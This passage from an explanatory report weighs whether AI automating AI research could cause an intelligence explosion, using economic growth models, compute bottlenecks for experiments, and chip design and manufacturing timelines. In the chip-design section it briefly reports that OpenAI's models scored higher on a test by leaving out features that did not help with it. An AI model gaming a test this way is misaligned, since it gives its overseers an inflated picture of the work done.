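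The calculation also assumes that nothing else slows the researchers down, such as a limit on how many experiments they can run or tasks that only people can do.

### Tasks that only people can do

Until AI can do all of the research, people have to do the rest. How much they hold back research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. Suppose AI does half of the research and people do the other, equally important half. The table shows how total research changes when AI becomes more productive at its half and people do the same work as before.

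| σ | AI becomes 10 times as productive | AI becomes infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times as much research | No limit |
| 0.61 | 2.1 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 1.35 times |

The rows for σ = 1 and σ = 0.5 give the same results as the comparison of tools and thought in the Intel example. When σ is 1, more AI work can always make up for less human work. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited progress on only some of them gives a limited gain. Tadepalli's limit for half the tasks, with σ at 0.61, is about sixfold rather than threefold because he lets people move to the remaining tasks.

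Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to study AI in 2019. They concluded that the tasks left to people could restrain growth indefinitely, but that growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the essential tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they matter.

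Jones and Tonetti find that automation has raised productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Across American business, machines got better at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on asking ChatGPT how quickly each industry had automated its tasks, an approach Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". Still, it fits the Intel example, in which better tools sped up only part of the work.

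With σ at 0.3, their model gives small gains from even extreme progress. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a third of the economy, total output would rise by less than a fifth. At 95% of all tasks, it would rise by a factor of about 3.6. In a simulation that continues past trends, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In another, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry and eventually take over every task. Incomes then become infinite, but not until around 2060. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the same point about research, where a computer can invert a matrix very quickly but someone still has to decide which one.

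These simulations cover the whole economy, so they probably overstate how slow the acceleration would be in AI research alone. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep comforting patients with dementia and rewiring old buildings for decades, but an AI company can train a better model without doing either. The weak links in AI research are more likely to be choosing directions, judging results and approving expensive training runs. AI systems may find these tasks hard too, but none of them requires physical work or a human presence.

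By contrast, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, presents a model in which economic growth becomes explosive if AI takes over just 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. Taking over 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in ordinary goods production, because hardware research has had such high returns.

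The low threshold depends on setting σ to 1, which assumes away the weak links. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks important, but reply that AI might take over new tasks quickly enough to offset the drag from the tasks still left to humans. They also warn that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to explode. They therefore disagree with Jones and Tonetti largely about how easily AI can make up for scarce human work and how fast the amount of human work shrinks.

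### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli tries to measure whether the human share of AI research is shrinking fast enough. In his model it never reaches zero, but progress can still accelerate if it falls quickly and the number of AI researchers also grows quickly. He expresses these requirements as two rates of return, both of which must be above 1:

- Efficiency returns are the number of times that inference efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
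- Capability returns are the number of times that the limit set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The limit is the amount of research the company could do with unlimited AI labour.

High returns on increasing the number of AI copies can't make up for low returns on improving the AI's capability, or vice versa. Extra copies can't do the tasks left to people, and a more capable AI adds little if the company can run only a few copies.

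Tadepalli combines four estimates of AI efficiency progress to get an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, an estimate based mainly on headcounts at leading AI companies. Comparing the two growth rates gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central value, doubling the cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than the twofold gain needed to keep up.

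The capability returns take more steps to estimate. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With σ at 0.61, this gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

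Both central estimates are above 1, but the intervals are wide. Tadepalli therefore ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The median capability returns in the simulations are 2.01, well below the central estimate, because many plausible inputs are less favourable. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

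The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. In the fifth of simulations where it is slowest, progress never accelerates, while in the fifth where it is fastest, progress accelerates 85% of the time. The four estimates behind Tadepalli's figure differ widely. Used alone, the estimate based on inference prices would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, while the one that counts only algorithmic gains that don't depend on larger training runs would give about 0.1. Uncertainty about σ hardly affects the result by comparison, even though Tadepalli lets σ range from 0 to 0.83.

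Even the wide intervals are open to doubt. METR's tasks are tidier than real research, so AI may be taking over research work more slowly than the time horizon implies. The staff growth figures mostly cover the years since late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need. His model treats an AI with better judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker, so it may miss an explosion that depends on much better choices of what to study.

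### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad thinks that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion very unlikely. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest take longer and longer to catch. An AI might be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, but it would still face diminishing returns because the underlying problem is, in his words, "a feature of problems, not agents".

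This is a good answer to an argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom suggested that AI might double in capability every eighteen months with a constant amount of human effort. In Jones's equation, this means β is zero, so ideas never get harder to find. If AI then takes over the research and λ is 1, growth becomes explosive. Bostrom based the suggestion partly on Moore's law, but Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant.

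But an explosion can happen even when β is above zero. In the worked example, β is 0.4 for both people and AI, as Thorstad's fishing comparison suggests, yet progress accelerates because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. His example of chips supports this reply, since *r* was about 5 even though each doubling came to need eighteen times as much effort. To rule out an explosion, he would need to show that β is larger than λ in AI research, and falling research productivity alone can't show that. Chan and colleagues give essentially the same reply to the general argument from diminishing returns, and conclude from Ho and Whitfill's estimates that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion.

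Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The estimates of *r* don't meet that standard, because most have ranges that include 1. But they don't justify his very low confidence in an explosion either, because about as much of the evidence lies above 1 as below it.

His strongest point is that the growth would have to last. Even a small decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement, and he cites the failed forecast of an infinite population to warn against extrapolating too far. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits.

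The timing of that fall matters a lot. Suppose AI researchers start with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, and the first doubling takes a year. If β suddenly rises to 0.8 after two doublings, progress never exceeds about 1.3 times its starting pace. If β rises after ten doublings, progress peaks at four times its starting pace and then slows, but AI still becomes a million times as efficient in less than twelve years, compared with twenty years at a steady doubling every year.

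## Whether compute for experiments limits faster researchers

The growth models discussed so far mostly count researchers and leave out the chips that run their experiments. Many sceptics think this is the models' biggest flaw. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster can plan an experiment almost at once, but still has to wait for the same chips to run it.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about computers in 1967. Adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest soon takes up most of the time. The formula now known as Amdahl's law is

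speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

For research, *p* is the share of the original time spent thinking, and *k* is how many times faster the thinking becomes. If thinking takes half the time and becomes 100 times as fast, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or just under 2. If thinking takes 95% of the time, the same improvement makes research about 17 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking could make it only 20 times as fast. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical essay, makes the same point about work whose last 5% needs human time.

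The law may even overestimate the speedup, because it assumes that chips are available whenever a researcher wants them. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who each think for five days and then run an experiment for five days. On average, 50 experiments are running at any time. If the thinking takes an hour or so instead, the researchers will want to run about 99 at once. But if 50 experiments already use all the company's chips, it can't complete experiments any faster than before. Faster thinking then helps only if it improves the experiments or reduces the compute they need.

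### Where the research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. It worked from press reports of documents shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which made research $2 billion and the total $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the company's other new models cost about $500 million, which left $4.5 billion, or about 90%, for other work.

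This estimate is rough, partly because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of the year. The 90% also covers more than experiments, since some of it went to generating training data and to models that OpenAI never released.

Two Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared these figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs.

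| Company | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that copies the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it already knows which methods work. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu also point out that the table measures money rather than calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably smaller.

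OpenAI's research compute has grown since then. Epoch AI reports a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. It also says the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. These figures don't show how much of the newer spending went to experiments.

The heavy spending on experiments supports the sceptics, since companies would have little reason to pay for so many if their researchers could work out the answers by thinking. Spending also gives a rough idea of how much more thinking would help. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget sensibly, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute makes up the rest,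 1% more thinking adds about a third of a percent to research effort.

That applies only to small changes. The effect of a hundredfold increase depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. The table shows how much research effort rises when thinking starts with a third of the weight and compute for experiments stays fixed.

| σ | Twice the thinking | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
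|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.30 times the effort | 3.2 times | 20 times | No limit |
| 1 | 1.26 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | No limit |
| 0.89 | 1.25 times | 2.0 times | 3.5 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 1.4 times | 1.49 times | 1.5 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |

### One set of data, two opposite answers

The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

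Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee. If it needs both in fixed proportions, the price change will make little difference. In their baseline model, the relationship is

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* the number of staff, *w* the wage and *p* the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

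Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. The relevant input is then the number of experiments the company can run at close to the size of its best model. They measured this by dividing research compute by the compute used for training, and repeated the analysis. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would not speed up progress.

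The answers differ because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. If compute becomes four times cheaper but the best models need 16 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs four times as much. In the baseline, companies appear to have bought more compute as it got cheaper. In the second version, they kept paying for experiments as these got more expensive, presumably because extra researchers couldn't replace them.

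The choice between these versions largely decides whether AI researchers could cause an explosion on fixed chips. In the notation of the growth models, Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for each case:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to be larger than β, so *r* must be above 1 as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to the weight of thinking. With a weight of one third, *r* must be above 3.
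- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier.

They find the last condition fairly implausible because, if it held, human researchers alone could cause an explosion. The second condition is also hard to meet, since Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9.

But these are conditions for growth that accelerates forever, and a σ below 1 doesn't rule out a large temporary speed-up. At 0.89, unlimited thinking would multiply research effort by 27. Even if duplicated work made the gain in progress smaller, a year's advances might take only a month or two. At 0.5, unlimited thinking would raise research effort by only 50%.

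### Why the data can't decide

The study's weakest figures are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. Every observation therefore has the same number of full-size experiments. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

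The ratio also fits poorly with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other work as on final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, because it would change only the constant in the equation. But if the true ratio changed as models grew, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

Fixing research compute at a third of training compute causes another problem in the second analysis, because it puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The analysis explains 98% of the variation, but much of that fit comes from this overlap. The only other variation is in the number of staff, which includes people who do no research.

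Whitfill and Wu note that if the baseline were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ. The estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero, which counts against the baseline. But it is hard to know how much weight this deserves, given how they constructed the data.

They also repeated the analysis with different data and assumptions.

| Version | σ in the baseline | σ if experiments grow with models |
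|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1, which by their own conditions would rule out unlimited acceleration even in the baseline. Changing one debatable assumption about how to price compute is therefore enough to reverse the favourable result.

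Wages might also have risen because having more compute made each researcher worth more to the company. With this method, such a rise could falsely look like evidence that compute replaces people. A check using variation in local wages, which a single AI company is unlikely to affect, gave estimates of 2.77 and 0.13. This helps with that problem, but not with the missing research figures. The data also come from years when people did nearly all the research and no company had a hundredfold increase in thinking without more chips.

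### Small experiments that predict large ones

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing ideas on small models. They train several at different sizes, plot how the error falls as compute rises, and extend the line to the size they want. The other $4.5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024 could have paid for 9,000 experiments that each cost a thousandth as much as all its final runs together. If experiments a tenth as large had been just as informative, it could have run 90,000.

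This reply to the sceptics is better than it first appears. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu represent the benefit of small experiments as a multiplier, *x*. If an experiment a thousandth of full size works as well as a full-size one, *x* is 1,000. A constant *x* has no effect on whether progress can keep accelerating. But AI researchers could try to raise *x* by improving prediction. If they raised it tenfold, the same chips would provide ten times as many useful experiments.

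Chan and colleagues say that extrapolation from very small models already works in some cases and that more research could plausibly improve it. But methods whose advantage grows with compute, such as the Transformer, can look unimpressive in a small trial, so a company would still need an occasional large run to check its predictions.

Nobody has shown how quickly or how far *x* can grow. It would have to keep growing to sustain an explosion, because each fixed improvement allows only a fixed number of extra experiments.

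### Cheaper experiments

Better software also reduces the compute needed for experiments, but this helps less if the experiments have to grow with the company's models. Suppose a discovery halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. The company could now repeat last year's experiments with half the compute. But it will probably use the same discovery to train a better model on all its chips. A test at a hundredth of the size of that run still needs a hundredth of the chips, so the company can't run more of these tests than before. Chan and colleagues make this point about Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for training and experiments equally.

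Companies could also leave their chips idle less often. Denain and Wu attribute the idle time in experiments to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, and AI agents can reduce all of these. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. If experiments now use the chips half as well as they could, fixing this would allow a one-time doubling of the number of experiments.

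Some discoveries need very little testing. An AI can check within minutes whether new inference code gives the same output in less time, whereas a new architecture may need a series of training runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes little compute, but they show why this might produce only a spurt of progress. Suppose half the compute a model uses goes to a process that AI researchers can easily improve, and half to one that they can't. Even if the first process no longer needed any compute, the model's overall efficiency would only double. Amdahl's law therefore applies to compute as well as to the researcher's time.

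### Better-chosen experiments

Better judgement about which ideas to test also gets more discoveries out of the same chips, but the gain is limited. If one idea in ten works, even perfect judgement can produce only ten times as many successes. Further gains would have to come from better ideas.

Choosing from more ideas brings diminishing returns, for the same reason that choosing from more embryos does. Suppose the value of ideas follows a bell curve and the researcher can always identify the best one. The best of ten ideas is then about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a thousand is about 3.2 above, so a hundred times as many ideas roughly doubles the advantage. If the researcher judges ideas imperfectly, the advantage is smaller in both cases.

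However, the value of ideas may not follow a bell curve. If a few are thousands of times as valuable as the rest, a larger search could be far more useful. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. This suggests that AI systems can have this skill too, but their predictions still need some evidence behind them. When an idea is unlike anything researchers have tried, past experiments may offer little guidance, and thinking about them for longer may not help.

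### Researchers who are ten times slower

We can also reverse the sceptics' thought experiment and imagine a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who work at a tenth of the speed. Chan and colleagues expect that AI progress would then slow dramatically. If they are right, chips can't be the only limit.

But a large loss from slower researchers doesn't guarantee a large gain from faster ones. Suppose thinking takes half the time in a ten-day cycle. By Amdahl's law, researchers who think ten times slower need 55 days, which is 5.5 times as long. Researchers who think ten times faster still need 5.5 days, because the rest of the cycle takes five days, so they work only 1.8 times as fast overall.

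The estimates of σ make the problem worse. Suppose again that thinking has a third of the weight and the company cuts the amount of thinking to a tenth. Research effort falls to 62% of its original level with a σ of 2.58, to 25% with a σ of 0.5, and to 10% with a σ of zero. When σ is zero, both inputs are essential, so the slowdown is largest even though additional thinking would be useless.

A dramatic slowdown could also mean that thinking has much more than a third of the weight, in which case faster researchers would help a great deal.

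### AI researchers and experiments on the same chips

AI researchers run on chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left for experiments. Serving customers takes the same chips, and OpenAI has written that demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute that went to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but they found no data on how large it had become.

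The amount of agent work researchers use is no longer trivial. OpenAI reports that by October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at customer prices. That would rent 50 H100 chips for a full day at $2 per chip per hour, although running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers.

OpenAI also asked its staff what they would give up to keep these agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that 101 people took part and that the agents' daily work per researcher had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays.

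If those two losses would hurt equally and σ is 1, the answers imply a weight of about 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for people, close to the two-thirds and one-third suggested by spending. With these weights, a hundredfold increase in thinking would raise research effort about 6.6-fold. But the answers are employees' guesses about small changes, and the calculation has to assume a value for σ.

More efficient inference frees chips for experiments, but no more than the AI researchers were using. Suppose AI researchers use a third of a company's research chips and experiments use the rest. If inference becomes twice as efficient, the same AI researchers need only a sixth of the chips, and the company can run 25% more experiments. Even if inference became free, the company could run only 50% more experiments, because experiments would then be using every chip.

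So far, companies have been able to increase both. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI's September report on research found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company was also buying chips very quickly, so the record doesn't necessarily contradict the sceptics. OpenAI cautioned that available compute may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, it also said that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the use of agents because research has many potential bottlenecks.

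### How a company could find out

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and propose that AI companies run an experiment. A company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so the company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

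The survey would be useful for detecting a σ near zero, because doubling either input alone would then achieve nothing, whereas doubling both would double research effort. But it probably couldn't distinguish between higher values. If thinking has a third of the weight, twice as many researchers would raise research effort by 20% with a σ of 0.5 and by 30% with a σ of 2.58. No manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart, yet a hundred times as much thinking would raise research effort by 49% with the lower σ and by about 1,900% with the higher one.

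A randomised trial with ten times as much AI labour would be more informative, since the gains would range from about 40% to 220%. AI labour is the only kind of labour a company could increase that much for a few months. The trial would have to keep each team's compute for experiments fixed and count the chips that run the agents separately. It would also need to last long enough to show whether discoveries made in small experiments still helped in a full training run.

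## Chip design, factories and laboratory work at physical speed

More chips would allow more experiments, and AI researchers could help by designing better ones. How much that helps depends on how soon chips based on a new design are running in a data center.

### From an idea to a working chip

Chip design starts with the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have and how they connect. Engineers then write code that describes how data moves through the circuits at each tick of the chip's clock, and run simulations to look for mistakes. Software converts the code into logic gates and arranges them on the chip. After final checks, known as sign-off, the company sends the design to a factory, a step called tape-out.

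Everything up to tape-out happens on computers. The factory then builds the first chips layer by layer on a silicon wafer, which takes three months or more for an advanced design. Engineers test these chips and often send back a corrected design before ordering large numbers.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, was a fast project, but it is still expected to take about two years to go from concept to first commercial use, and about half of that time comes after tape-out. According to ServeTheHome's conference report *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI had a concept for the architecture in late 2024, taped out in late 2025 and had its Codex coding model running on the chip in early 2026. Getting from first code to tape-out took about nine months. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI's partner Broadcom expects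 commercial use by the end of 2026 and large volumes only in 2027.

| Stage | Recent or typical time | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A few months to a year | Thinking |
| Code, verification and layout | 9 months for Jalapeño, usually 18 months to 2 years | Thinking, with computer simulations |
| First chips | 3 months or more | Physical |
| Testing and correction | Several months, longer if the design goes back to the factory | Both |
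| Volume manufacture | 3 months or more for each batch, often a year or more to reach full output | Physical |
| Building a data center | 1 to 3 years | Physical |
| Connecting it to the grid | Often several years | Physical and administrative |
| Building a new chip factory | 3 years or more | Physical |

Companies can work on the last three while engineers are still designing the chip, so the total time can be less than the sum of the separate times, but they have to start early enough. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

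### A tenfold cut in design time

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design, 4 months to manufacture for the first time, 6 months to test and correct, and 8 months to produce in volume and install in an existing data center. If AI makes the design stage ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the total falls from 36 months to 19.8, so the project is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if design took no time, the project would still take 18 months.

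A company that already designs its chips in nine months would gain less. Its total time would fall from 27 months to 18.9, a speedup of only 1.4 times.

Chip companies can partly get around this by working on several generations at once. Tom's Hardware's *This is how AI should be used*, based on an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, reports that OpenAI's second chip is approaching tape-out and its third is in development. If design took a few weeks, a company could tape out a new chip every month and, once the first arrived, receive a better one every month.

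This would make chips improve more often, but it wouldn't shorten the feedback loop. In the example, a faster chip can't speed up the AI that designs its successors until 18 months after tape-out. By then, the company would have taped out about 18 more designs without using the new chip, although better software could have improved the AI in the meantime.

Ho also doubts that OpenAI will do such fast projects back to back. He doesn't want to tape out a chip that is 2% better than the last, because the gain wouldn't justify replacing the installed chips. Larger gains often depend on new manufacturing technology, which chipmakers develop through physical experiments.

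### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip, the best-known attempt to automate part of chip design, decides where to put the large blocks of memory on a chip. It places one block at a time, and a program scores the finished layout on estimates such as total wire length. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system to produce higher-scoring layouts. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, AlphaChip's developers claimed that in less than six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months.

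Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) says that Google has used AlphaChip in four generations of its AI chips. Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* describes development time falling from years to hours, but this claim is easy to misread because layout is only one stage of development.

Other chip researchers disputed even the claim about layout. In 2023, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version of the method against a commercial tool and against simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about accepting bad ones. Both often produced better layouts than the method did. Igor Markov, who worked for the design-software company Synopsys, argued in 2024 that the *Nature* paper left out too much for anyone to check its results.

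AlphaChip's developers replied that Kahng's team hadn't first trained the system on other layouts, which was how it was supposed to learn, and had given it much less compute. This is a serious objection to the test, but outsiders can't run a better one on Google's chip designs because the company keeps the details secret. Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but not that they are better than those a well-run conventional tool would have produced.

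### Newer attempts

Two of AlphaChip's developers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025. It has raised $335 million and was valued at $4 billion in its latest funding round. Designers usually divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each one separately, but Ricursive aims to optimise the whole chip at once. Goldie hopes to cut design time to a week, which would make it worthwhile to design special chips for uses that are now too small to justify the cost.

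According to Elektroniktidningen, Ricursive's software covers the stages from converting code into gates to sign-off. Someone still has to choose the architecture, write the code and verify it first. Even if the entire design took a week, four months of manufacturing would make up about 95% of the time to get the first chips.

OpenAI has published more specific results, though it is reporting on its own models. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI says its engineers began using o3-mini on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. It estimates that its models' proposed changes reduced the area of the logic circuits in two of the chip's main calculating units by about 13% and 10%. In later work with the chip company AMD, a model improved parts of the company's main graphics processor by up to 14% on measures of power, speed and area. OpenAI calls this roughly a year of progress in less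 than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing.

Improving circuit designs suits AI because a program can check that a rewritten circuit behaves exactly like the original and measure whether it is smaller or faster. The model can make thousands of attempts without anyone manufacturing a chip. A good score can still be misleading. OpenAI's models scored higher when designing small processors from written requirements than when improving existing ones, but OpenAI notes that in the first task the models could leave out features that didn't help with the test.

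It is hard to say how much AI shortened Jalapeño's nine-month design time, because nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* points out that Broadcom reuses a lot of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, which also saves time. Ho says the team avoided difficult features such as chip stacking, and used conventional software for sign-off because there was no real alternative.

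AI may have saved as much time after tape-out. A new chip needs kernels, the programs that carry out a model's main calculations on it. Peddie reports in *OpenAI's Jalapeño* that Codex wrote fast kernels within two months for models that weren't in the original plan, without help from specialist engineers. Some ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing human-written versions. So some of the time after tape-out is also spent on thinking, which faster AI can shorten.

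Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that Architect Labs said in August 2026 that AI had developed almost all of one of its chips. The article adds that human engineers across the industry still define architectures and make the fundamental design decisions.

### The loop through money

AI can also increase the supply of compute by earning the money to buy more chips. OpenAI (2026) describes a loop in its announcement of Jalapeño: efficient chips lead to better models, which attract more customers, whose payments finance the next generation of chips.

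80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of a human professional. It might then earn $20 or even $200 an hour. How fast the loop runs depends on how many new chips each existing chip can pay for:

growth in the number of chips per year = yearly profit per chip ÷ price of a new chip

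Suppose a new chip costs $50,000, including its share of the data center, and the company spends all its profits on more chips at the end of each year.

| Revenue per chip per hour | Yearly profit per chip | Number of chips after a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $4,400 | 1.09 times as many |
| $5 | $26,000 | 1.5 times |
| $20 | $158,000 | 4.2 times |
| $200 | $1.7 million | 36 times |

If profit per chip and the price of chips stay the same, this growth is exponential at a constant rate. The rate rises if AI becomes more valuable or chips become cheaper. More capable models push profit per chip up, but a larger supply of AI labour pushes it down, because companies have to lower their prices to find work for all the copies. AI companies also spend investors' money, so they can buy chips years before their own revenue would pay for them.

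80,000 Hours considers the evidence stronger for this loop than for the one through algorithms, partly because doubling the number of chips clearly doubles the compute available for training and inference. AI revenue and spending on chips have also grown together, which supports this view.

The money available for chips also depends on what kind of work AI can do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A model that was very good at speeding up training runs but poor at its customers' work could improve algorithms quickly without bringing in much revenue to spend on chips.

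### Memory, factories and electricity

Chip production limits how much even a very profitable company can buy. If factories are already at full capacity, doubling what companies spend on chips mostly doubles the price. In the table's $20 row, doubling chip prices would reduce growth from 4.2 times to about 2.6 times.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and only three companies make most of it. Two of them, SK Hynix and Micron, had sold all their 2026 supply before the year began. They are building more factories, but these take years too. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in 2022 and in late 2025 expected its first output in mid-2027.

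Electricity is scarce as well. Peddie reports that OpenAI finds power harder to get than money or floor space, and that connecting to the grid now takes longer than installing the hardware. In 2024, the utility that serves northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, warned that big new projects might wait up to seven years for power. Some companies therefore generate their own electricity with gas turbines. xAI did this in Memphis, where it set up a large data center in an old factory in about four months.

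Better chips help here because they do more work with the same electricity. In tests on three public models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's chips, so a data center could nearly double its output without a larger grid connection. The gain takes time to arrive, though. Peddie reports that OpenAI's near-term target is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño capacity, 1% of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI and Broadcom plan to finish installing by the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) adds that the chip isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI still needs NVIDIA's chips for that.

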